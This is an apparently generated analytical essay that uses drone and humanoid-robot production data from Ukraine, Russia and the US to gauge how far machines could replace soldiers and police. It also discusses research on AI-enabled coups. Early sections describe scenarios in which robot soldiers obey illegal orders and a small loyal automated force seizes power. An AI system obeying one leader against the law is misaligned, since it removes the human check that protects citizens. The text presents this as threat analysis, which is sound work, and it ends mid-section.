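# Drone and humanoid robot output as a measure of how far machines could replace soldiers and police

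## Why the number of machines matters as well as what each can do

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a remote pilot or by software. A humanoid robot has a human-like upper body and moves on legs or wheels. Both armies in the war in Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers, and a few manufacturers, most of them Chinese, have begun to sell humanoids by the thousand. Production figures for these machines usually appear in news about the war or industry, but they also bear on the older political question of how many people a government needs to enforce its orders, and what would change if machines did part of that work.

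### Rulers and the people who can refuse them

Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that most dictators lack the resources to govern alone, and so share power with notables whose support they need. Svolik (2012) distinguishes two dangers to such a regime, one from the masses and one from the elites inside it. Soldiers and police matter to both, because they repress the masses and their commanders usually belong to the elites.

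The obedience of soldiers and police has limits. In Sudan in 2019, scattered protesters defied the security forces for more than three months without setting off many defections. Then the opposition gathered in a single sit-in outside the military's headquarters. According to an account on Brewminate, soldiers wavered at once, protected the demonstrators against loyalist militias on the second day, and turned on the government within a week. In that account, defections spread through doubt. An officer who dislikes an order begins to wonder whether colleagues will carry it out, and an order to kill many people raises that doubt in every officer at once. One person's disobedience can also be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov as having disobeyed a system that favoured protocol when he classed a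 warning of incoming missiles as a false alarm in 1983.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that power spreads through society, whether or not the ruler likes it, because military force needs personnel, administration needs civil servants and the economy needs workers. AI able to do all of that work would remove this check by letting a leader replace those people with systems that obey one person. They do not think AI systems would have such loyalty by default, and they expect real pressure for military systems to follow the law. But they also expect leaders to push for personal loyalty, armies to hurry for fear of falling behind a rival, and designers to struggle over what a machine should do when the law and the commander disagree. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers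 during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots then obey some illegal orders.

The economics writer Noah Smith had made a version of the argument a decade earlier in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), where cheap autonomous drones free the wealthy from relying on everyone else. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, returned to it in January 2026. The Decoder reported that his main worry about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button". Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to shape regulation. That may be a fair complaint about timing or motive, but it doesn't refute the argument about dependence, which makes no claim about when such machines will arrive.

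### Ability and quantity come apart

Forethought says it worries most about military AI that is both fully autonomous and widely deployed. A country could meet either condition without the other.

To replace its soldiers and police, a government would need enough machines as well as capable ones. A single robot as capable as the best police officer could not watch the next street while it searched a flat, and anyone who wanted to avoid it could go elsewhere. A million machines that could not tell a protester from a passer-by, or could not get past a locked gate, could do a great deal of harm, but a government could not use them to collect taxes, break a strike or arrest a particular person.

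The second case is closer to the present. In a 2026 statement on its dealings with the US Department of War, Anthropic distinguished the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine from fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved. It judged that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine also shows what large numbers of drones can do without full autonomy. Vision of Humanity puts Russia's dead and wounded at about 1.4 million, which suggests that infantry has become easier to kill but is still necessary. Noah Smith goes further in *The future of war is the future of society*, where he regards an early prediction that drones would make the rifle-carrying infantryman obsolete as spectacularly confirmed.

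The two conditions, ability and quantity, also change at different speeds. Once software can do a soldier's job, copying it costs little, and Forethought's researchers think AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030. But each machine needs its own motors, batteries and place on an assembly line. Existing machines, including those bought for warehouses, could therefore gain the ability quite suddenly, while quantity has to build up over years. This is the main reason to count machines before they are capable enough to worry about.

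### The kinds of machine, and what each could enforce

Coercion involves several different jobs. Police and soldiers kill and threaten to kill, but they spend far more of their time keeping watch, guarding buildings, searching houses, moving crowds and detaining people.

The most familiar machine of the Ukraine war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its own camera and that usually destroys itself when it strikes. *Automating the Kill Chain* describes how some now "lock on", using their own software to pursue a target once a person has given them one. An FPV drone can kill, frighten and, until its battery runs down, watch people, but it cannot detain them. Long-range attack drones, such as the Russian Geran, a descendant of the Iranian Shahed, fly one way and have a range of hundreds of kilometres or more. A government could use them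 to bombard a rebel town but would find almost no use for them in ordinary policing.

Interceptors are drones that bring down other drones. They don't coerce people directly, but they could matter a good deal in a struggle for power by shielding a palace from army units loyal to the old government. Including them in a count of "attack drones" overstates how much force the drones could use against a population.

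A ground robot is an unmanned vehicle on wheels or tracks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of the Estonian THeMIS, which can navigate by itself and has been used on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian units use ground robots mostly to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. With a weapon or camera attached, the same vehicle could hold a checkpoint or block a road, but most ground robots cannot get past stairs or doors.

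Humanoids have a suitable shape for the remaining jobs, because stairs, doors, cars and handcuffs are designed for human bodies. That doesn't show they have the skill to do those jobs, and Vision of Humanity reports that most military robots are expected to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. Humanoids are also scarce. In 2025, the two largest Chinese makers sold a little over 5,000 each, and all American makers together sold fewer than 500. The machines that might suit policing are therefore far rarer at present than those suited to killing.

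### From the factory to a working force

People often use "production" to mean three different quantities. Capacity is what factories could make in a year with full funding and every part they need. Output is what they made in a given period. The fleet in service is the number of working machines at a given time, after losses and retirements.

Suppose a country's plants could build 10,000 police robots a year, but money and parts run out at 6,000. Capacity is 10,000 and output is 6,000. If each robot lasts two years, the fleet grows until it levels off at 12,000, because by then as many robots wear out each year as leave the factory. With FPV drones the same output gives a very different fleet. If each drone waits two weeks in a store and then flies once, about 230 exist at any moment. (All these numbers are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.)

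The fleet is still only the first term. A rough working formula for the force at one ruler's disposal is:

*coercive capacity = machines in service × availability × work each does per hour × share under one command, less the people the machines still need*

Availability is the share of all hours in which a machine can work, after time lost to charging, repair and transport. Suppose the ruler controls four in five of the 12,000 robots, or 9,600. If they are available half the time, 4,800 are at work at any hour. If each does half as much in an hour as a human officer, they do the work of 2,400 officers on duty. Machines have an advantage here because they can work more hours than people. An average American worker works about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, according to figures that Forethought cites, so keeping 2,400 officers on duty day and night takes roughly 11,700 on the payroll. But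 the robots also need staff. With one operator or technician on the payroll for every four robots, the 9,600 robots need 2,400 people, so the ruler has replaced about 9,300 officers on balance.

The last term, the number of operators per robot, can cancel any reduction in personnel. If each working robot needs its own operator at all times, 4,800 operators must be on duty, which requires employing about 23,400. That is twice the number of officers whose work the robots do. A ruler with such a fleet would depend on more people who can refuse orders than before.

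The ratio of people to machines deserves as much attention as factory output. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists one drone per operator among the limits on ordinary weapons, along with the operator's freedom to refuse an unethical order. The ratio is already changing. DroneXL (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Chinese military showed a single operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones, although a demonstration is very different from controlling a city whose residents do not want to cooperate.

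The formula has two weaknesses. It has no single answer, because the work per hour depends on the job. An FPV drone can't make an arrest, for example, so its work per hour on that job is zero, whatever the size of the fleet. The formula also subtracts people one for one, even though a few technicians able to switch off the whole fleet would have a veto far out of proportion to their number.

### Seizing power and holding a country

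The amount of force needed depends on its purpose, and some coups have needed very little. Forethought cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, the 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can carry out a coup. Soldiers facing a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. The plotters try to change that guess by taking the radio station, announcing that the senior generals support them, and occupying a few well-known buildings. When nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers take it as true. A tenth of the army can succeed against a majority that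 dislikes them, as long as those who oppose the coup don't find out that they are the majority. Davidson applies the same reasoning to machines. If 10% of an automated army were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which covers global problems, host Rob Wiblin asked Davidson for the smallest set of robots that could stage a coup. Davidson guessed that perhaps as few as 10,000 drones could seize the key targets and intimidate the key people. This assumed an AI that was also very good at political strategy and could build alliances and make the force look bigger than it was.

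The ability condition applies here too. Ten thousand drones with a pilot each would require 10,000 people willing to join a coup, far more than Ghana's plotters needed in 1981. That number of drones becomes alarming only if software flies them, but in that case low output offers little protection. The two leading humanoid makers together sold more than 10,000 machines in 2025, when the industry had barely started, and small drones are much easier to build. Forethought adds that what a factory could produce matters more than what it was built for, since a plant for general-purpose robots might switch to weapons quickly and quietly.

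Holding a country is a much larger job than seizing one. One garrison can hold a radio station, but holding a country requires somebody at the ports, power stations, tax offices and several hundred towns, all at the same time and for years. It also requires cooperation. Davidson recalls on AXRP a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so wide that the rest of society would no longer cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who takes on this job by building an army and police force of drones and robots to put down uprisings.

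Davidson spoke to 80,000 Hours about a million drones that could follow individuals around and make sure they did their work. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports that Amodei has warned of one leader controlling ten million. Both figures are round, and neither man seems to have derived his from anything. In the United States, the country Davidson mostly has in mind, a million drones could follow at most one resident in about 340 at a time, and fewer while some of them are charging. But no police force follows everybody, and people who might be under watch often behave as if they were.

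A ruler who has just seized power inherits the old army and police, most of whom will probably keep doing routine work such as directing traffic and guarding warehouses. The machines would have to carry out only the orders that people refuse, especially orders to fire on a crowd, and be strong enough to face any soldiers who changed sides. That could take far fewer machines than replacing every officer, but still many more than a coup, because people may refuse orders in many cities at once.

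## Counting the drones made in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia now make small armed drones by the million, and reached that scale within about three years. They are the clearest example of how fast a country can increase production of such machines when it has to. The numbers are hard to use because they come from governments at war, and because reporters often treat planned output, factory capacity, signed contracts and delivered drones as the same thing.

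### Ukrainian output year by year

The Ukrainian figures are fairly consistent up to 2025. Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, reports that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. It also reports a plan to make 7 million in 2026, which deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev announced at a NATO conference. The 2025 figure was still partly a projection when Boev spoke, but in April 2026 the ministry counted more than 4 million drones for 2025 and was aiming for more than 7 million in 2026, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026).

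Contract and delivery figures are usually lower than output figures. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW, notes that the Ukrainian government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024, though the country made about 2.2 million. Volunteers and army units probably bought much of the rest. In June 2025, then defence minister Rustem Umerov put capacity at 4 million drones a year and said the army had received up to 1.5 million so far, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* (2025). At that pace, deliveries would have reached 3 million by December.

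The figures for 2026 vary widely. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year in its report *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky later said, "We make 10 million drones a year." TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) describes his figure as output in its title and as capacity in its first sentence. Another TechRadar article, *More than any other country in the world*, cites independent analysts who expected 5 or 6 million.

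Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the highest estimate of actual output for 2026. He said in a November interview that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors. The title of RBC-Ukraine's article about the interview, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), presents the drones as already made, although five weeks of the year remained.

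| Year | Drones | Kind of figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 1.6 million | government contracts | OSW |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | output | OSW, Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | 4 million | capacity | Umerov, June 2025 |
| 2025 | up to 1.5 million | deliveries, January to June | Umerov, June 2025 |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | output | defence ministry, via Wall |
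| 2026 | over 7 million | plan | Boev; defence ministry, April 2026 |
| 2026 | over 8 million, FPV only | capacity | security council, January 2026 |
| 2026 | 10 million | capacity, also reported as output | Zelensky |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million | forecast of output | independent analysts, via TechRadar |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million, FPV only | estimate of output | Firsov, November 2026 |

Firsov's estimate is higher than the ministry's plan even though he counted fewer types of drone, and he spoke as a soldier who doesn't keep the ministry's accounts. Contract spending gives a rough check on both figures. In 2024, contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias bought 1.6 million drones, at about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,700) each. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), reports contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first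 half of 2026. At the 2024 average price, that would buy 4.7 million drones. The true number could be quite different, since a long-range drone costs many times as much as an FPV drone and a factory may take until winter to fill an order signed in June. Still, the plan of 7 million looks affordable, and 8 or 9 million is possible.

Other figures for 2024 are less consistent. OSW puts the revenue of Ukraine's drone companies at up to 100 billion hryvnias, but the value of the aircraft output they sold at only 42.9 billion. The value of output sold rose by about 80% from 2023, while the official count of drones rose by 175%. Drones may have become much cheaper, or the statistics may have missed the home workshops, but the published data are not enough to tell.

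Combat missions provide another check on drone output. Romanenko (2026), in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, cites Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, for nearly 357,000 combat missions by Ukrainian unmanned systems in April 2026. That is about 4.3 million missions a year, and some reconnaissance drones flew more than one. An army receiving 7 million drones a year could fly that many missions and have plenty left over for training, storage and failures. The mission count is therefore consistent with the plan, but it would also be consistent with considerably fewer drones.

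### How 3.7 times became 370%

In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry published a statement about orders placed by one buyer, its Defence Procurement Agency. The statement does not support the headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the article's text gives the ministry's numbers correctly.

RBC-Ukraine's *Міноборони у рази збільшило поставки дронів Силам оборони* (2026), which has more of the original wording, reports that over recent months the agency had ordered about 5.5 times as many drones of all types as in the same months of 2025. Its FPV orders for 2026 were already 54% above those for all of 2025, and deliveries of FPV drones had grown almost 3.7 times.

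If the agency received 100 drones in the earlier period, growth of 3.7 times means it received 370 in the later one, a rise of 270%. A rise of 370% would have brought the number to 470.

A bigger problem than that slip is that the ministry was describing deliveries, which can rise because factories made more drones, because the agency cleared a backlog, or because it bought drones that volunteers used to buy. The ministry was also counting only FPV drones, and only one agency's share of them. *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the ministry merged that agency with the state logistics operator on 1 January 2026, so some of the growth may be purchases that moved from one organisation's accounts to another's.

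Even without this background, a reader could have caught the error, because Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025 and a 370% rise would mean nearly 19 million in 2026. That is almost double the capacity that Zelensky had claimed, and even a 270% rise would mean almost 15 million. The ministry's ratio is less implausible if it applies only to FPV drones. OSW had expected a little over 2 million of the drones made in 2025 to be FPV drones, and 3.7 times that is at least 7.4 million, not far below Firsov's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that the agency bought the same share of all FPV drones in both years.

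Daily rates cause similar problems. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day* gives the average rate of deliveries for December 2025. Over a full year, that rate would amount to almost 350,000 interceptors, but the security council's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) puts the number made in 2025 at 100,000. Output in a fast-growing industry is nearly always highest in the latest month, so projecting that month's rate over the whole year overstates the total.

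### Russian FPV drones

Russia publishes growth rates for its drone industry but few totals, so most of the available totals come from Ukraine. In April 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). Three weeks later Syrskyi cited a military intelligence report that put the numbers at 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. Bloomberg then published the same numbers and credited Ukrainian intelligence, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026). These three reports have a single source, so they do not confirm one another. EU commissioner Andrius Kubilius has said that Russia is ready to use 7 to 9 million drones in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's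 *Russia Could Field Up to 9 Million Drones in 2026*, and he may well have been drawing on the same intelligence.

TechRadar, also citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports a much lower figure: Russia probably makes between 1.2 and 1.8 million drones a year. That range covers drones of every kind, so the gap with 7.3 million FPV drones is even wider than it looks. Part of the gap exists because the 7.3 million is a plan and TechRadar's range is for actual output. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the General Staff's statement implies that Russia already made about 4 million FPV drones in 2025.

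The low range also fits badly with what Ukrainian commanders say about the front. In *Russia plans to use up to 1,000 attack drones against Ukraine*, Tyshchenko (2026) quotes Syrskyi as saying in January that the two sides had roughly equal numbers of drones. In April the General Staff claimed that Ukraine was using 1.3 strike drones for every one Russia used. If Ukraine was using 5 to 7 million drones a year, that ratio implies that Russia was using roughly 4 to 5.5 million.

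Russia's federal statistics service, cited by Bloomberg, reported that production of drones and related aviation systems was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, after average growth of 68% in 2025. The defence ministry says deliveries of drones to the troops more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to AiF's *Минобороны РФ увеличило поставки БПЛА в войска более чем в два раза* (2026). Moscow has reasons to exaggerate, but these rates are, if anything, faster than the growth of about 70% in the Ukrainian account. They don't show how many drones Russia makes, because that also depends on the 2025 total. If Russia made 1.8 million drones in 2025, growth of 117% would give 3.9 million in 2026.

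Output of several million FPV drones in 2026 therefore seems much more likely than output of fewer than two million. The low range may date from an earlier year. No outsider has published a count that could show whether Russia reached 7.3 million.

### Russian long-range drones

Long-range attack drones are easier to count because they are larger, there are fewer of them, and Ukrainian air defences track them as they cross the country. Even so, published figures range from about 80 to 1,000 a day.

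Syrskyi said in January 2026 that Russia planned to increase production so that it could use up to 1,000 drones a day against Ukraine. Литвин (2026), published the next morning, gave 1,000 as a production figure in its title, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* ("Russia plans to turn out 1,000 drones a day"). Launching 1,000 drones in one day is far easier than making 1,000 every day, because an army can build up a stock first. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych, 2026) summarises an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, based on data from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. Defense Express found no support for production of 1,000 a day, but thought that Russia could occasionally launch that many from stock.

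The same HUR data include a Russian plan for 110,000 long-range drones in 2026, made up of 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 decoys, which are cheap aircraft meant to draw Ukrainian fire. Without the decoys, the plan matches a New York Times estimate that Russia was making about 30,000 one-way attack drones a year in 2025 and planned to double that, as reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually* (2025). Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reports that in October HUR put Russia's drone order for the year at more than 100,000. This is probably the same programme in rounder numbers.

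Vadym Skibitskyi of HUR said Russia planned to make 11,000 drones in August 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Скільки ударних дронів Росія планує виробити у серпні* (2026) calls them all strike drones, but the list of types includes the basic Gerbera, which Russia often uses as a decoy. Skibitskyi also said that output had fallen in July while factories switched to the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, so multiplying the August figure by twelve would overstate the year's output.

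Syrskyi also said in January that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day, the claim that fits worst with the other figures. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* reports that he gave a similar figure of more than 400 long-range drones a day, and that Russian industry had fulfilled 106% of the year's state order. But Defense Express put January output at about 142 a day, rising to 455 by December. Both numbers go back to Ukrainian military intelligence.

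### Testing the Russian claims

A country can't go on launching more drones than it makes. For any period,

*output = launches + growth of the stockpile + drones lost before launch*

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, adds up the launches that the Ukrainian air force reports after each attack. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, including 3,065 strike drones. The institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts 6,583 launches in April 2026, including 4,335 strike drones.

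| Long-range drones | Per day | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2025, strike drones only | 82 | output |
| Defense Express, January 2026 | 142 | estimate of output |
| Launches in December 2025 | 166 | count |
| Launches in April 2026 | 219 | count |
| HUR, order for 2026 | over 274 | order |
| HUR, whole of 2026 | 301 | plan |
| Skibitskyi, August 2026 | 355 | plan |
| Syrskyi, January 2026 | 404 | claimed output |
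| Syrskyi, January 2026 | up to 1,000 | ambition for use |

If Russia was making 404 drones a day that winter and launching 166, it was storing more than 7,000 a month. That is possible, but its stores would have filled quickly. A simpler explanation is that 404 was a peak, a target, or a count that included more types of drone. The Defense Express estimate fits the launch counts better. A straight line from 142 a day in January to 455 in December passes through about 227 in April, close to the 219 that Russia launched. This agreement isn't independent proof, because the analysts may have known the launch counts when they made the estimate. Their January figure also looks low. They put 2026 output 40% above 2025, which implies that output averaged about 215 a day in 2025 and then dropped by a third at the New Year.

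Launch counts are a poor guide to factory output unless they are added up over many months. Russia launched an average of 203 drones a day in July 2025, but only 75 a day in the first part of August. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* suggested that the fall might be due to Ukrainian attacks on component makers, supply problems, or preparation for one very large strike. British Defence Intelligence blamed the weather for a fall from about 5,400 launches in November 2025 to 5,100 in December, according to the Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026). In September 2026, analysts said that Russia was holding back jet-powered drones, according to CBS News' *Russia is stockpiling weapons to intensify attacks on Ukraine, analysts say* (2026), so launches of that type may be well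 below output.

Nobody counts FPV launches in this way. For those drones parts are a better check. A standard FPV drone has four motors, so 7 million of them need 28 million. Ukrainian makers supply only 14% of the motors for the country's FPV drones, according to a Ukrainian institute that Euromaidan Press cites, which would leave about 24 million to import, and customs records ought to show them. (Nearly 600,000 light drones also came in ready-made from China in 2024, by OSW's count. They belong in a count of what the army flies but not in one of what Ukraine makes.)

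The same reasoning applies to Russian airframes. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked papers from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Shahed-type output by 78%. If both numbers refer to the same increase, Russia was already making about 36,000 a year. That is somewhat above the New York Times estimate for 2025 and well below HUR's plan for 2026. The figure is useful because it is based on a document that Russian officials wrote for one another.

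The supply of engines is more likely than the budget to limit Russia's output of jet drones, since Skibitskyi says that all of the engines come from China. Zelensky said in September 2026 that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained Russian documents allotting $12 billion to jet-powered drones and loitering munitions for the next year (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Skibitskyi puts the price of a jet engine at $35,000 to $40,000. If Russia made 2,000 to 3,000 jet drones a month, around a fifth or a quarter of the August plan, it would need 24,000 to 36,000 engines a year. These would cost $0.8 to $1.4 billion, which the budget would easily cover.

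Satellite images can show a drone factory's growth and signs of activity, but not how many drones it makes. Russia builds most of its Gerans in the Alabuga special economic zone, near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan. The Washington think tank CSIS traced the site's growth from two buildings under construction in late 2021 to as many as 116 in early 2026. The Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) reports that Radio Liberty's analysts measured 340 hectares of further growth between May 2025 and May 2026. *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, by Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, describes a late-November image in which snow lay on every visible roof except those of the two buildings that made the drones. Warm roofs mean that people are at work inside, but they don't show how many drones are made there, and a new hall may stand empty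 for months until its machine tools arrive. CSIS cites a reported rate of more than 5,500 drones a month, or about 180 a day, which is consistent with the launch counts.

Outside evidence confirms that Russian production is large and growing, and it gives a fair idea of the amount for long-range drones. But the figures of 7.3 million, 404 a day, 110,000, 11,000 and $12 billion all come from Ukrainian officers, officials or agencies, regardless of which newspaper reports them. The launch counts are also Ukrainian, though a false count of last night's attack would be harder to sustain than a false estimate of a factory's plans. Alarming estimates of Russian plans help Ukraine ask its allies for tens of billions of dollars a year, but it also needs accurate estimates to decide how many interceptors to buy. Some exact figures, such as a state order fulfilled at 106%, suggest that somebody has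 seen real documents. Those documents would mostly contain plans, which Russian managers may have inflated for their superiors.

### How production grew so fast

Ukraine turned to FPV drones in 2023 because it was running short of artillery shells, according to the security council. The basic design is simple enough for amateurs to build. It has a frame with four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, and most of the parts are commercial. Early in the war the state underfunded its drone units, so volunteers raised money for them, and many people began assembling drones in makeshift workshops at home.

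OSW counts 41 new aircraft makers registered in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025. The category includes conventional aeroplanes, but drones account for nearly all the growth. The security council now lists more than 160 makers of FPV drones alone. Because production is spread so widely, a Russian missile that hits one workshop destroys very little of it. But it also meant that Ukraine's drone forces were flying more than 250 models in 2025, with uneven quality and no common way of operating them.

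State orders made drone manufacturing profitable. At the end of 2023, when the industry had just made 800,000 drones, Zelensky announced a target of about a million a year. Drone companies lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022, then earned 4.6 billion in 2023 and 13.8 billion in 2024. OSW reports that the 2025 state budget set aside 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) for Ukrainian-made drones. But going by the ministry's later comparison, the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth only about 167 billion in the first half of that year.

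Buying was often the bottleneck. In December 2024 the government began requiring a certificate for each drone model to bring some uniformity, but the paperwork delayed purchases and gave officials a new opening for bribes. The government then let fighting units choose their own drones. By mid-2025 it was giving brigades 2.5 billion hryvnias a month to spend directly, but Umerov said that some left the money unspent because they had nobody who knew how to run a purchase. So the procurement agency opened an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where a unit picks its drones and the agency signs the contract and pays. Items in stock arrive in nine days on average. Since March 2026 the ministry has also ranked models by their results in combat and used the ranking to guide its central orders. A maker whose drones miss loses customers within weeks, much sooner than a normal defence ministry would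 notice the problem.

Russia has relied more on scale and standard designs. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Bloomberg that Ukraine still led in several drone technologies but that Russia had learned to copy new ones quickly and mass-produce them. At Alabuga, Russia began with an Iranian design and Iranian help, and CSIS credits cooperation with Iran and North Korea for a build-up that ran ahead of schedule. The management is fairly open about the plant, and Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues (2025) describe a television report in which its director, Timur Shagivaleev, discussed it while standing among rows of finished drones.

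A ruler who wanted machines so as to depend on fewer people would probably learn more from Russia's Alabuga plant than from Ukraine. Ukrainian output grew because hundreds of firms, thousands of volunteers and the brigades wanted the drones to reach the front, and a government that had lost their support could not have got the same output by ordering it. Alabuga needs state money, a foreign design, imported parts and workers it can house in dormitories next to the assembly halls.

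## Drone output in the United States and China, and the parts every producer needs

Neither the United States nor China has put its industry on a war footing, so their current drone output understates what they could make. Ukraine's wartime output, for example, grew at least 600-fold in three years, from between 3,000 and 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

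A better estimate starts from whatever stops factories from making more. In peacetime that is usually a lack of orders, which a government can fix with money. Next come floor space and trained workers, and a government can get both by converting civilian factories. Parts are harder, because a drone with three of its four motors doesn't fly. For a country trying as hard as it can,

*possible output = the smaller of what its assembly lines can build and what its scarcest part allows*

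Suppose a country can assemble 2 million four-motor drones a year but can get only 3 million motors. It can finish only 750,000 drones, and adding assembly halls won't raise that number. Ukraine avoided this limit by buying parts from China, and Just Security reports that almost 89% of Ukrainian drone makers still depend on Chinese components. The United States is barring its own military from buying Chinese parts, while China makes nearly all the parts it needs.

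### The American Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon is trying to create an industry for small attack drones by promising to buy from it. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a two-year, $1.1 billion program with four competitions called Gauntlets. After each one, the Pentagon orders drones from the best performers. It wants orders to grow from 30,000 drones per round to 150,000, and the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000.

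The original target for the whole programme was more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, but the War Department's later target is more than 200,000 by 2027. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in charge of the programme, told the Senate that the first 30,000 drones would cost about $150 million. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* estimates that the 56,000 drones in the second round would cost roughly $282 million. If the remaining $670 million or so of the budget all went on drones, it would buy about 220,000 at $3,000 each, but only 134,000 at $5,000, which is roughly the price in the first two rounds. The programme's total would then be around 310,000 or 220,000, so the original target was realistic only if the price came down.

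The second Gauntlet began in June 2026 at Camp Grayling in Michigan, where 49 companies flew 79 types of drone at their own expense. Nineteen companies advanced, nearly all of them privately held and most of them young (Terrill, 2026, *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry*). Each then had to deliver 120 drones with non-Chinese motors and batteries at least two weeks before the main event or face disqualification, so the contest tested the companies' manufacturing as well as their aircraft. In August, soldiers with a few days' training flew the drones at Fort Carson in Colorado. The two sets of missions required strikes about 20 kilometres away and attacks inside buildings and trenches. The rules favoured drones that could recognise targets themselves or let one operator direct several.

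The drones had improved a good deal in six months. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. In September the Pentagon named nine winning companies and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them.

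Deliveries have lagged far behind orders. In June the War Department announced that it had accepted its first batch and bought 30,000 drones in the first round. But the programme's website listed only 20,000 on order that month, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). One company, Neros, had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040. The other companies had shipped 560 in total. By 25 August the website showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, some of them still awaiting inspection. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, though the schedule had allowed four and a half months. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* attributes the delays to a shortage of parts that the companies can legally use.

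### American output beside Ukraine's

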